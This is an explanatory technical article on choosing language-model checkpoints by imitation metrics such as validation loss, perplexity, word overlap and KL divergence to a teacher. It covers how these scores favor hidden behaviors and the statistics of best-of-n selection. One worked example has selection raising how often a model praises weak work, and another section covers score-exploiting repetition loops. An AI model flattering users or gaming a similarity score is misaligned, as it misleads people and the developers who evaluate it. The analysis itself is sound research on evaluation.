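# Model selection by imitation metrics, and the behaviors it favors

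## From many checkpoints to the one that people judge

Model selection by imitation metrics is the practice of choosing among versions of a trained machine-learning model by measuring how closely each one matches an example, such as a set of stored answers or another model's output. Developers of language models and robot controllers use these measurements because a computer can make them cheaply, without anyone reading the output. Developers usually choose a version before people compare the model's answers and before training it on those people's judgments. By then, the other versions have been ruled out, along with whatever they did differently.

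### The pipeline

A language model begins as a *pretrained model*, a network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In the next stage, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers show the model prompts paired with good answers and raise the probability it gives to each token of those answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as imitating an expert and relates it to behavior cloning, an older technique in which a controller learns directly from recorded demonstrations.

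The *teacher* is the model or person that the new model should copy. In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model learns to match a teacher model. The student can study answers that the teacher has already written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given at each token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes how Meta used on-policy distillation to train a 30-billion-parameter model for personal devices from a teacher called Muse Spark.

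During training, software saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals. Any checkpoint that the developers could keep is a *candidate*. To compare candidates, developers hold some examples back from training, each with a stored *reference answer*. *Validation loss* is the average negative log-probability that a candidate gives to these answers, so a lower loss means a closer match. To measure it, the software feeds the candidate each reference answer and records the probability the candidate gives each token based on the text before it, without having the candidate write anything.

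The automatic filter, whatever score it uses, leaves one checkpoint, and the *human feedback stage* works on that. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers fit a *reward model* to the verdicts they have. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on post-training, describes it as a model that compresses complex human judgments into a single score. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

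$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point higher than another answer, raters should pick A about 73 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning (RL) then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, and the developer releases the model.

Recent pipelines have more training stages between SFT and human judgment than this outline suggests. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes SFT, then RL on tasks with automatic checks, then RL from human feedback, then more RL on automatic checks. *GLM-5* (2026) describes SFT, then RL for reasoning and for agent tasks, then a general RL stage for human-style alignment, then a final round of distillation. A choice made at the end of SFT can therefore come several stages before the first human preference.

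### Where the candidates come from

A single modest project can produce dozens of candidates. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one model to criticize a chatbot's answer and another to rewrite the answer based on that criticism, both using feedback and edits that people had written. They trained the criticism model for 1,858 steps, saving a checkpoint every 200, and tried three learning rates, which control how far each step moves the model. If they saved checkpoints on the same schedule in all three runs, they had about thirty candidates for the criticism model alone.

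Random seeds multiply the number of candidates again. A seed determines the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained models of three sizes with four seeds each. Extra epochs, or passes through the same data, add more candidates.

Changing the data mixture can make a model better at one task and worse at another, so choosing between mixtures also means choosing how the model behaves. The Allen Institute for AI tested different mixtures for *Olmo 3* (2025), starting from a base of 100,000 examples and adding up to 100,000 from one category at a time. Adding prompts with precise instructions raised the score on an instruction-following test from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered the score on a coding test from 35.4 to 25.0.

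Developers can also create a new candidate by averaging the weights of several checkpoints, a technique known as merging. The final SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3's reasoning model is a weighted merge of two runs with different learning rates, and NVIDIA passed a merged base model on to alignment in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merges but kept the unmerged checkpoint that had already been chosen.

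People cannot rate every checkpoint this way. For their final check, Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 50 prompts, so comparing two systems took 150 judgments. Thirty candidates form 435 pairs, which would need 65,250 judgments under the same procedure. Comparing every candidate with one fixed baseline would need only 4,500, but the results would be imprecise. On the 44 prompts that gave usable verdicts, Wang and colleagues found the new system better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the two systems were equally good, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eleven. Those systems differed a good deal, with the new one generating roughly sixteen times as much text per answer, so neighboring checkpoints are likely to be much harder to tell apart.

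There can be too many comparisons to make even when the judge is a machine. In the human feedback stage of *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a reward model compares them in pairs. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons per prompt, which the team considered prohibitive, so they arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one only with the next, making 16 comparisons in all.

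### What the kept checkpoint does next

In the classic recipe, the kept checkpoint is used in three ways after SFT. Huang and colleagues describe them in their reproduction of a 2020 OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts.

Labelers compare summaries sampled from the selected SFT model and from other models, so they can only express preferences about summaries that these models produced.

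Developers also build the reward model from the selected SFT checkpoint. They copy the checkpoint, add a new output layer that returns one number for a whole answer, and train the copy on the labelers' comparisons. At the start of this training, the reward model can distinguish only what the SFT checkpoint had learned to represent.

Finally, a frozen copy serves as the *reference model*, an anchor for later training. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and a language model that chases its score without restraint can drift into odd text. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

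$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, have moved from those of the SFT checkpoint. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, also has the SFT checkpoint in its formula.

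Current developers often reassign some of these jobs. Wang and colleagues collected feedback on answers from a range of existing models, including several from Mistral and Google. For the preference training of its reasoning model, *Olmo 3* pairs answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a tiny one, without human ranking. NVIDIA built the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* from a Qwen model, and *Apertus* (2025) used existing reward models. The RL stage of Olmo 3 has no KL penalty.

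Despite these changes, later training still starts from the kept checkpoint's weights. Some teams now also use the checkpoint to choose which problems the model will practice on in RL. NVIDIA ran its SFT checkpoint on every RL task and removed the tasks it always solved. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, the developers sampled eight attempts per problem from the checkpoint about to enter RL and dropped problems with a success rate above 62.5 percent.

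### What developers disclose about the choice

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the engineering around RL, treats checkpoint selection as a separate decision about which available version of the model should enter RL. Eleven reports from 2025 and 2026 describe how a team chose a checkpoint, and seven of them name a rule. The share that name a rule is probably lower across the industry, because papers that discuss the choice are easier to find than papers that don't, and the count excludes companies that keep their recipes private.

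None of the seven teams reports choosing a checkpoint solely by its closeness to a teacher or to reference answers. HelpSteer3 comes nearest. Wang and colleagues set aside 5 percent of each dataset and kept the checkpoint with the "best validation performance", which was step 1,400 of 1,858 for the criticism model and the last step, 385, for the editing model. They do not say that this means validation loss. They also used MT Bench to select checkpoints, and because GPT-4-Turbo grades the answers in that test from 1 to 10, an AI judge had a part in the choice. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) lists four conditions for the checkpoint that enters SFT: lower validation loss, stable training, intact general abilities and better benchmark results after SFT.

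The remaining five rules depend mainly on what a candidate can do. The German–English team used benchmarks to choose its base model. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) bases entry into RL on the length of the model's own attempts and on pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* tries. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) selects by task success on held-out questions and explicitly rejects validation loss. Olmo 3's developers shortlisted candidates with an evaluation suite and then asked each one informal "vibe-test" questions. This last step lets people look at several candidates before the final choice, but only those already shortlisted.

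*Paritok-4B* (2026), which describes a model that shortens the working context of coding agents, gives the most candid account. Its developers chose not to stop training at the lowest loss, reasoning that loss measures agreement with one teacher's answer and not usefulness to the agent. They scored the last five checkpoints on 100 held-out examples and found little difference between them. The final checkpoint had the best scores for textual overlap with the reference, but it compressed some material harder than its settings allowed. They released an earlier one, step 2,000, because it was the only one to pass all four tests on real workloads. A stated rule may still not be enough to reproduce the choice, since the developers add that anyone who repeats the published comparison will arrive at step 2,200 instead.

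Four reports give less detail about how a checkpoint was chosen. *SignalReasoner* (2026) started RL from an SFT checkpoint it describes only as intermediate, because starting from the final one led to noticeably worse accuracy. Nemotron 3 Super identifies its base model as a merge. Nemotron 3 Nano started RL from a checkpoint with about three epochs of SFT, although one with about five existed, and the report gives no rule for choosing between them. In *Think Twice* (2026), the choice was an accident. The team wanted to distill several specialist models into one, but an automatic cleanup had deleted the reasoning specialist's checkpoints at steps 40 and 50, so they used the weaker one from step 78 as the teacher. The team now protects such checkpoints from deletion until a test suite has picked the best.

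On this evidence, developers do not usually report selecting by imitation alone at the step before human feedback. Imitation scores are used at other steps, where they are discussed less. Jiang and colleagues cite a method that sets the proportions of the training data to minimize validation loss, which limits the possible models before there are any checkpoints to compare. At the end of the pipeline, Meta had to shrink Muse Glimmer from 55.7 gigabytes to under 20, and it ranked the compressed versions by how closely their loss on held-out text and code matched the original's. The closest match averaged 75.6 percent on 15 tasks, compared with 75.7 for the full model. Imitation is a sensible measure there because every candidate is a rounded copy of the model Meta wanted to preserve.

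Loss is a less dependable guide when candidates have learned different things. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports discarding a long pretraining run after a faulty data mixture and too high a learning rate damaged the model's ability to handle text. The loss on text eventually recovered, but the benchmark scores did not.

Wang and colleagues found a subtler case in their editing model, which after SFT returned about 30 percent of answers unchanged, even when the feedback pointed out clear faults. They suspect the training loss caused this. Human editors leave most of an answer alone, so a model that copies the whole answer still predicts most tokens correctly. Validation loss is the same calculation on different examples, so it would favor copying too. Anyone who read the output could see this problem, and the team added comparisons in which a good edit beats no edit. After RL, the copying stopped.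 Most habits of a language model are harder to spot, and raters who see only one checkpoint have nothing to compare it with, so some behaviors can get through selection without anyone having decided to keep them.

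## Choosing a similarity measure

Validation loss would favor the copying habit of Wang and colleagues' editing model, but a score that counted only the words the human editors changed would give no credit for copying. A developer who picks a similarity measure therefore also decides, usually without meaning to, which habits to favor.

Common similarity measures differ in whose text they score and in how much of a model's prediction they compare. Some score stored answers. Others score text the candidate model has written, which takes longer but is closer to what a rater will eventually read.

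### Loss, perplexity and token accuracy

For a prompt $x$ and a reference answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, validation loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the candidate's probability for a token and $y_{<t}$ is the reference text before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Since the reference text already exists, one pass through the network scores every token at once, and no teacher has to run.

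*Perplexity* is $e^{L}$. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a paper on simulating people with language models, explains that a perplexity of $k$ means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among $k$ tokens. Perplexity and loss always rank candidates in the same order, so a developer can use either to choose. Both depend on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. If one model's tokenizer cuts a sentence into ten tokens and another's cuts it into fourteen, their losses are averaged over different numbers of tokens and can't be compared directly. *Bits per byte* avoids this by dividing the total loss, converted to bits, by the length of the raw text in bytes.

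*Token accuracy* comes from the same pass. It is the share of positions at which the candidate's most probable token is the reference token:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = y_t\right]$$

Token accuracy ignores confidence, so a correct token with 51 percent of the probability counts as much as one with 99 percent.

In all these formulas, the software scores each token given the reference text before it, never the candidate's own text. This is called *teacher forcing*. Suppose a reference solves an equation in ten lines, and a candidate would drop a minus sign in line two. The mistake counts against the candidate at only one token, because the software supplies the correct line two before scoring line three. In use, the candidate would have to continue from its own wrong line. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) describes this as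 a mismatch between the contexts of training and those the model generates for itself. The mismatch is more serious for robots and software agents, where each error changes the situation for the next action.

Teacher forcing also barely penalizes errors in length. Scoring stops where the reference stops, so a candidate that tends to ramble after reaching an answer is penalized for at most one badly predicted end marker.

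### What an average over tokens hides

Dividing by $N$ gives every token the same weight, so the word that decides whether an answer is right counts as much as a comma. In a 1,000-token solution whose correctness depends on one digit, a candidate that gives the correct digit a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 nats on that digit, which adds only 0.007 to the average. A second candidate gives the digit a probability of 0.90, but if it gives each of the other 999 tokens 0.89 where the first gives 0.90, the first candidate still has the lower loss.

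In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger version of this for a broad class of transformers, the networks behind most language models, on the task of copying a string of 0s and 1s. If such a model copies some arbitrarily long string correctly and with near certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. They tested a string of all 0s against one that differed only in having a 1 at the end. As the strings grew, the model's predictions for the two became almost identical, and it got the final digit wrong. Because log-perplexity is divided by the length of the string, this error barely changed it. They found the same trend in a small transformer trained for the task and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

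Averaging is not the only problem. Veličković and colleagues also consider a yes-or-no task in which a model has accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer the same confidence $c$. Its log-perplexity is

$$-a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)$$

A model that is right 70 percent of the time with 70 percent confidence has a log loss of 0.61. One that is right 80 percent of the time with 95 percent confidence has a log loss of 0.64, which is worse. Choosing by perplexity, which rises with log loss, would keep the less accurate model because the other is overconfident. In a study that followed many checkpoints of a model in training, this happened mainly when the test data differed from the training data.

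Loss can also rise while a model improves. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that ordinary language models kept improving on benchmarks after their validation loss started to rise. This can happen because multiple-choice accuracy depends on the gap in loss between the correct option and the others. If the correct option's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.3 while a wrong option's rises from 2.5 to 3.4, the model picks the right answer by a wider margin.

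Much of the measured difference between two models comes from tokens that matter little. In *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on a 30-billion-parameter teacher until progress leveled off, then examined where the two still disagreed on 500 math problems. About 60 percent of the disagreements involved just 100 kinds of token, most of them whitespace, formatting marks, mathematical delimiters, digits, or words such as "So" and "Wait". Intervening on these tokens hardly changed the student's reasoning. Digits can decide a math answer, though, so a developer could not safely exclude all these tokens from the comparison.

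*Learning What to Imitate* finds a similar pattern in text written by the teacher. When a student is confident of one token and the reference has another, the mismatch is often in spaces, line breaks and fragments of arithmetic. A candidate can move up a ranking by adopting the reference's formatting.

### Word overlap

Word-overlap measures compare finished answers. The candidate writes a response, and the software counts the words or short phrases it has in common with the reference. BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, is based on precision, the share of the candidate's phrases that also occur in the reference:

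$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right)\exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log P_n\right)$$

$P_n$ is the precision for phrases of $n$ words, $r$ is the length of the reference, and $c$ is the length of the candidate's answer. The first factor lowers the score of answers that are too short. ROUGE, a family of measures from summarization research, is based mainly on recall. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate's answer.

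The counting takes almost no compute, but generating the answers takes much more, since a language model produces them one token at a time. The developer can then score the model's real output, without teacher forcing, and doesn't need access to either model's probabilities. If the teacher is a commercial model that returns only text, this may be the only kind of comparison available.

ROUGE-1 measures shared words, so it can score an answer that contradicts the reference above one that paraphrases it. Suppose the reference is "Take the tablet with food." The answer "Take the tablet without food" contains four of the reference's five words and scores 0.8, while "Swallow the pill during a meal" contains only "the" and scores 0.2. Storing several references for each prompt helps, but most prompts have too many good answers for a developer to store them all. Validation loss has a similar fault,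 because it counts only the probability the model assigns to the stored wording, not the probability it assigns to an equally good paraphrase.

Comparing meaning instead of wording does not necessarily make similarity a better guide to performance. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how closely students' answers matched their teachers', first with a score based on BLEU and then with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. With either measure, closeness to the teacher was only weakly related to how well the students performed.

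### Comparing probabilities with a teacher

When a developer can run the teacher, the software can show both models the same text and compare their predictions for the next token. The simplest comparison is *top-1 agreement*, the share of positions at which both models have the same favorite:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v q(v \mid s_t)=\arg\max_v p_\theta(v \mid s_t)\right]$$

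Here $q$ is the teacher's distribution and $s_t$ is the text so far. The computation takes one pass through each model, plus generating the text if the student writes it. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out that a student can do well on such measures even when its probabilities differ substantially from the teacher's.

Two competent models will often agree because both are right, so high agreement does not always come from copying. As a control, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) proposes training a second student in the same way from an independent teacher. If the second student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement reflects general competence.

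KL divergence, which appeared earlier as the penalty that holds a model near its SFT checkpoint, uses all the probabilities. It has two directions:

$$\text{forward: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

$$\text{reverse: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p_\theta(v)\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{q(v)}$$

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes a student most for neglecting something the teacher often does. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalizes a student most for often doing something the teacher almost never does. Papers use these names differently, so it helps to check the formula. For example, *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) uses "forward KL" for the measure described here as reverse KL.

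Choosing the direction of KL is separate from choosing the text on which to compute it. For whole answers, forward KL strictly requires text drawn from the teacher, and reverse KL requires text drawn from the student, but at a single position either formula works on either text. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used forward KL on a fixed set of teacher-written passages to compare the student on the same text before and after training.

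Full KL is expensive to move around. Modern vocabularies can reach 250,000 tokens, according to Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ResOPD*, and the teacher has a probability for each of them at every position. A 30,000-token reasoning answer would involve 7.5 billion probabilities, or 15 gigabytes at two bytes each. Many systems therefore have the teacher return only its $k$ most probable tokens, along with its probability for the token the student chose. Using just the top $k$ introduces a systematic error. The log-ratio on the chosen token,

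$$\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{q(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

gives the right reverse KL on average if the student samples from its full distribution, but individual values vary widely.

These comparisons assume that both models split text into tokens in the same way. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the student splits the marker that opens its reasoning into three tokens, while the teacher splits it differently. The teacher therefore gives the student's first token a low probability, even though both models are producing the same marker. When the team excluded troublesome special tokens from the comparison during training, the student's average on five math benchmarks rose from 36.4 to 40.7.

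The last measure, the *teacher's likelihood of the student's own text*, is the cheapest way to use a teacher on real output. The student writes an answer and the teacher scores it:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log q(y_t \mid x,y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_\theta$$

To measure how likely the student's answers are under the teacher, the software needs one number per token from the teacher and no probabilities from the student. Reverse KL combines this likelihood with a term for the variety of the student's answers. Without that term, a student scores best by always giving the teacher's most probable answer.

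### One prompt, two students

A small example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and one bad one, each a single token for simplicity. The teacher gives A and B a probability of 0.495 each and the bad answer 0.01. The first student gives A and B 0.35 each and the bad answer 0.30. The second gives A 0.98 and the other two answers 0.01 each.

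Forward KL for the spreading student is

$$2\times0.495\ln\frac{0.495}{0.35}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.30}=0.31$$

and for the committed student it is

$$0.495\ln\frac{0.495}{0.98}+0.495\ln\frac{0.495}{0.01}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.01}=1.59$$

Reverse KL for the spreading student is

$$2\times0.35\ln\frac{0.35}{0.495}+0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.01}=0.78$$

and for the committed student it is

$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.495}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.495}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.01}=0.63$$

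The ranking flips. Forward KL favors the spreading student, and reverse KL the committed one. The other measures divide as well:

| Measure | Spreading student | Committed student | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (lower is closer) | 0.31 | 1.59 | Spreading |
| Reverse KL (lower is closer) | 0.78 | 0.63 | Committed |
| Loss, stored answer is A | 1.05 | 0.02 | Committed |
| Loss, stored answer is B | 1.05 | 4.61 | Spreading |
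| Loss, averaged over many answers sampled from the teacher | 1.05 | 2.34 | Spreading |
| Teacher's log-likelihood of the student's answers (higher is closer) | −1.87 | −0.74 | Committed |
| Reverse KL on the teacher's top two answers only | 0.00 | 0.64 | Spreading |

Which student is better depends on how it will be used next. The spreading student gives a bad answer three times in ten, so anyone who read ten of its responses would probably object. The committed student is nearly always right but gives B only once in a hundred tries, so raters who might prefer B would rarely see it.

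Validation loss averaged over many of the teacher's answers equals forward KL plus a constant, so the two always rank students in the same order. With only one stored answer per prompt, the result for that prompt depends on which good answer the developer happened to store. If the stored answer was B, the committed student's loss is 4.61 nats, even though A is also a good answer.

In the last row, the software keeps only the teacher's two most probable answers and rescales both models' probabilities to add up to one. The spreading student now matches the teacher perfectly, because the calculation discards the 30 percent that the student puts on the bad answer. Fu and colleagues rescale in the same way during training but keep the teacher's top 32 tokens, so the discarded share is usually far smaller. It still consists of the probability the student gives to tokens the teacher is unlikely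 to choose.

The divergence estimate is noisy because the log-ratio varies widely from one sampled answer to the next. For the spreading student, the true divergence is 0.78, but the log-ratio is −0.35 when the sample is A or B and 3.40 when it is the bad answer. Averaging thousands of samples would give a stable estimate, but a few dozen might not be enough to separate two similar checkpoints.

### When a loop looks like agreement

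Scoring the student's own text avoids teacher forcing but can miss faults in that text. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems using on-policy distillation, with OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher. In some answers, the student repeated the same words in a loop. The teacher's probabilities on the repeated tokens stayed close to the student's, so the comparison gave little sign of the problem. In a longer example, the student kept checking after it had reached an answer, repeated "wait", and drifted into malformed text. Many of those tokens still had a high probability under the teacher.

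This happens because the teacher predicts the next token from the text in front of it. After a sentence has appeared ten times in a row, an eleventh copy is a sound prediction, even for a model that would never have started the loop. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an answer in which a student kept repeating "You are a helpful assistant." The two models' most likely tokens matched at every position of the loop, and the median KL fell to 0.0004 nats. In the paper's controlled tests, sixteen repetitions cut the KL 63-fold. Given the beginning of a student's loop, the teacher continued it in 93 percent of cases.

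Averaging KL over tokens makes matters worse because it can reward looping. Suppose two candidates write the same 200-token solution with an average KL of 0.5. One stops there, and the other loops for another 7,800 tokens with an average KL of 0.0004. The looping candidate's overall average falls to 0.013, which makes it look almost forty times closer to the teacher. Summing the KL would remove this reward but barely penalize the loop, since the totals would be 100 and 103.

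Rules that look stricter can also fail. *Pass the Baton* (2026) describes a method that accepts a student's token whenever it is among the teacher's top choices. At the end of one repeated answer, the teacher assigned a probability of 73.7 percent to stopping and 16.4 percent to the token that restarted the loop. The method accepted the restart token because it was still among the top choices.

Training against such a score can produce a model that repeats itself. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student trained on a Qwen3-4B teacher hit the length limit in 99.4 percent of its answers, and 38 percent of them had severe repetition. The teacher hit the limit in only 2.1 percent of its own answers and had no severe repetition, yet its probabilities favored the student's overlong, repetitive responses. The student's accuracy still rose by 5.2 points. In the same paper,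 training with a different teacher, JustRL, raised accuracy by 16.2 points without severe repetition, so the failure depends on the pair of models.

Zhang and colleagues trace one cause of these loops to the token that ends an answer. In one of their teacher-student pairs, the teacher assigned the student's usual end token a probability about six billion times lower than the student did. The comparison made the student less likely to use its own end token without teaching it to use the teacher's.

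All these loops arose in training, where the model can adapt to the score over thousands of updates. Choosing among finished checkpoints optimizes the score less strongly, but a checkpoint that already loops would get the same undeserved credit. Counting the share of answers that reach the length limit and the share that repeat a phrase many times would reveal the problem. Validation loss would miss it, because reference answers contain no loops for the candidate to continue.

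A developer might look only at the worst disagreements instead of agreement, but even large disagreements can be trivial. Yu and colleagues offer some support for the approach. Training a small student on the 20 percent of positions where it matched the teacher worst raised its math score from 6.87 to 14.58 percent, while training on the 60 percent where it matched best raised it only to 7.18. But Armandpour and colleagues give the example of a teacher that would write "four" where the student writes "4", which standard methods treat like a correction to the reasoning. For two small Qwen3 students, they estimated whether following the teacher at individual tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer. The size of the KL predicted this only weakly, with correlations below 0.05.

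### The choice of reference text

A developer who has settled on a formula still has to decide what text to run it on. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a pretrained model with 80 billion parameters. Yandex used small training runs to predict the best learning rate and batch size for the full model, judging each run, as is usual, by its loss on held-out documents from the training data. To test the prediction, the team halved the recommended batch size and adjusted the learning rate to match. If the prediction was right, this should not have helped, but ten benchmarks improved, one got worse and 48 showed no significant change. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences in 59 comparisons.

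Yandex then ranked models by loss and by average benchmark score and compared the two rankings. The rankings agreed 42 percent of the time when loss was measured on held-out training documents. With other validation text, they agreed 94 percent of the time on a code set, 93 percent on a set built from benchmark data, and 87 percent on selected web documents.

The three high figures are partly circular. Yandex chose the code sets because they agreed with programming benchmarks, and the benchmark set resembles the tests it is used to predict. The web set is the least circular, although Yandex selected those documents too, for their relevance. To find out how well any set works, a developer would have to test it on models and benchmarks that were not used to choose it.

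The 42 percent figure is also hard to interpret because Yandex does not define the agreement score alongside it. If the score is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, guessing would give 50 percent, and the conventional method did slightly worse than that. If it is a correlation, 42 percent is a modest positive relationship. The comparison also used pretrained models and benchmarks, and did not include human ratings of the models' answers.

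Other research is more favorable to validation loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with several ways of getting more from limited data, and found that their downstream results fell on a single curve when plotted against validation bits per byte. For tasks too hard for small models, the downstream result was the loss on the correct answer, so that half of the comparison plotted one loss against another. The other half used accuracy on five benchmarks and showed the same pattern.

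Loss is also usually less noisy than task accuracy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably from one checkpoint to the next, particularly in small models, while bits per byte generally gives smoother curves. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best score on one benchmark may be picking one that scored well by chance.

Differences between the candidate models partly explain the conflict. The models on the single curve shared a research setup. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) compared models from different families and found that loss on generic text did not predict their ranking on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Models with very different scores had similar losses. A few token-level statistics computed on text from the task itself, including how each model's confidence was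 distributed over easy and hard tokens, predicted the ranking far better.

Loss is more likely to be informative when comparing checkpoints from a single SFT run than when comparing unrelated models, provided the reference answers resemble the work the model will do. Candidates trained on different data mixtures are harder to compare, because a mixture that happens to resemble the validation text has an advantage. The choice of validation text can also affect a model well before there are finished checkpoints to compare. When Yandex switched to its new validation sets, the predicted best learning rate rose by about 60 percent, and the team trained the final model at the new rate.

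## How strongly picking the best score changes the model

After choosing a measure and a validation text, a developer ranks the candidates and keeps the one with the best score. Discarding the other candidates improves the score without changing any weights, whereas training improves it with gradients, which are calculations of how each weight should change. How much the score improves through ranking depends on how many candidates there are and how much they differ.

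### The winner's expected score

Suppose a developer trains $n$ candidates independently and their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Count each score in standard deviations above the average, flipping the sign for measures such as loss, where lower is better. The winner's expected score is

$$m(n)=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\phi(x)\,dx$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the curve below $x$. The integral weights each possible winning score by the chance that one candidate gets it and all the others do worse. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a shortcut that works for up to 100 million candidates:

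$$m(n)\approx\left(0.2069\ln\ln n+0.942\right)^4$$

The best of 10 candidates should score about 1.54 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 about 2.51, and the best of 1,000 about 3.24. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before.

Selection also shifts unmeasured traits that correlate with the score. When a trait has a correlation of $r$ with the score and both are normally distributed, the winner's expected trait is $r\,m(n)$ standard deviations above average. David and Galambos established this rule, which *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates for use in search algorithms. With a modest correlation of 0.3, the expected shift is 0.46 standard deviations with 10 candidates and 0.75 with 100.

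Suppose the score measures how close a candidate is to a teacher that usually corrects users' false claims. The candidates correct 60 percent of such claims on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and those closer to the teacher correct somewhat more ($r=0.3$). The closest of 10 candidates should correct about 64.6 percent, and the closest of 100 about 67.5 percent.

Now suppose the same teacher tends to praise weak work. The candidates do this 20 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the rate has the same correlation with the score as before. The best of 10 should praise weak work about 22.3 percent of the time, and the best of 100 about 23.8 percent. For every million users who submit weak work, the best of 100 would give about 38,000 more undeserved compliments than the average candidate. Even the change from 20 to 22.3 percent would be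 easy to miss, because a developer would have to grade about 4,900 answers from each of two models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

These figures are averages over many selections. At a correlation of 0.3, the winner's trait varies almost as much as a random candidate's, so in about a third of selections, the highest-scoring of 10 candidates would still praise weak work less than the average candidate does.

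The spread among the candidates matters as much as their number. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 75 SFT runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each and found a median accuracy gap of 3.5 percentage points between a run's best and worst checkpoints. With about ten checkpoints, that gap implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 points, so selecting by a score that has a 0.3 correlation with accuracy would gain about half a point. The true gain would be smaller because some of the gap is measurement noise.

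### A limit on the shift

The same mathematics describes best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and a scorer keeps the best one. Research on that technique provides a limit on how far selection can shift a distribution. Let $u$ be a candidate's rank as a fraction, from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. Before selection, every value of $u$ is equally likely. The winner's rank has density $nu^{n-1}$, so its KL divergence from the original distribution is

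$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence from picking the best score is 1.40 nats for 10 candidates and 3.62 for 100. It measures how much selection changes the odds of the developer ending up with each candidate, so it isn't comparable to the KL penalty in preference training, which measures how much one model's answers shift.

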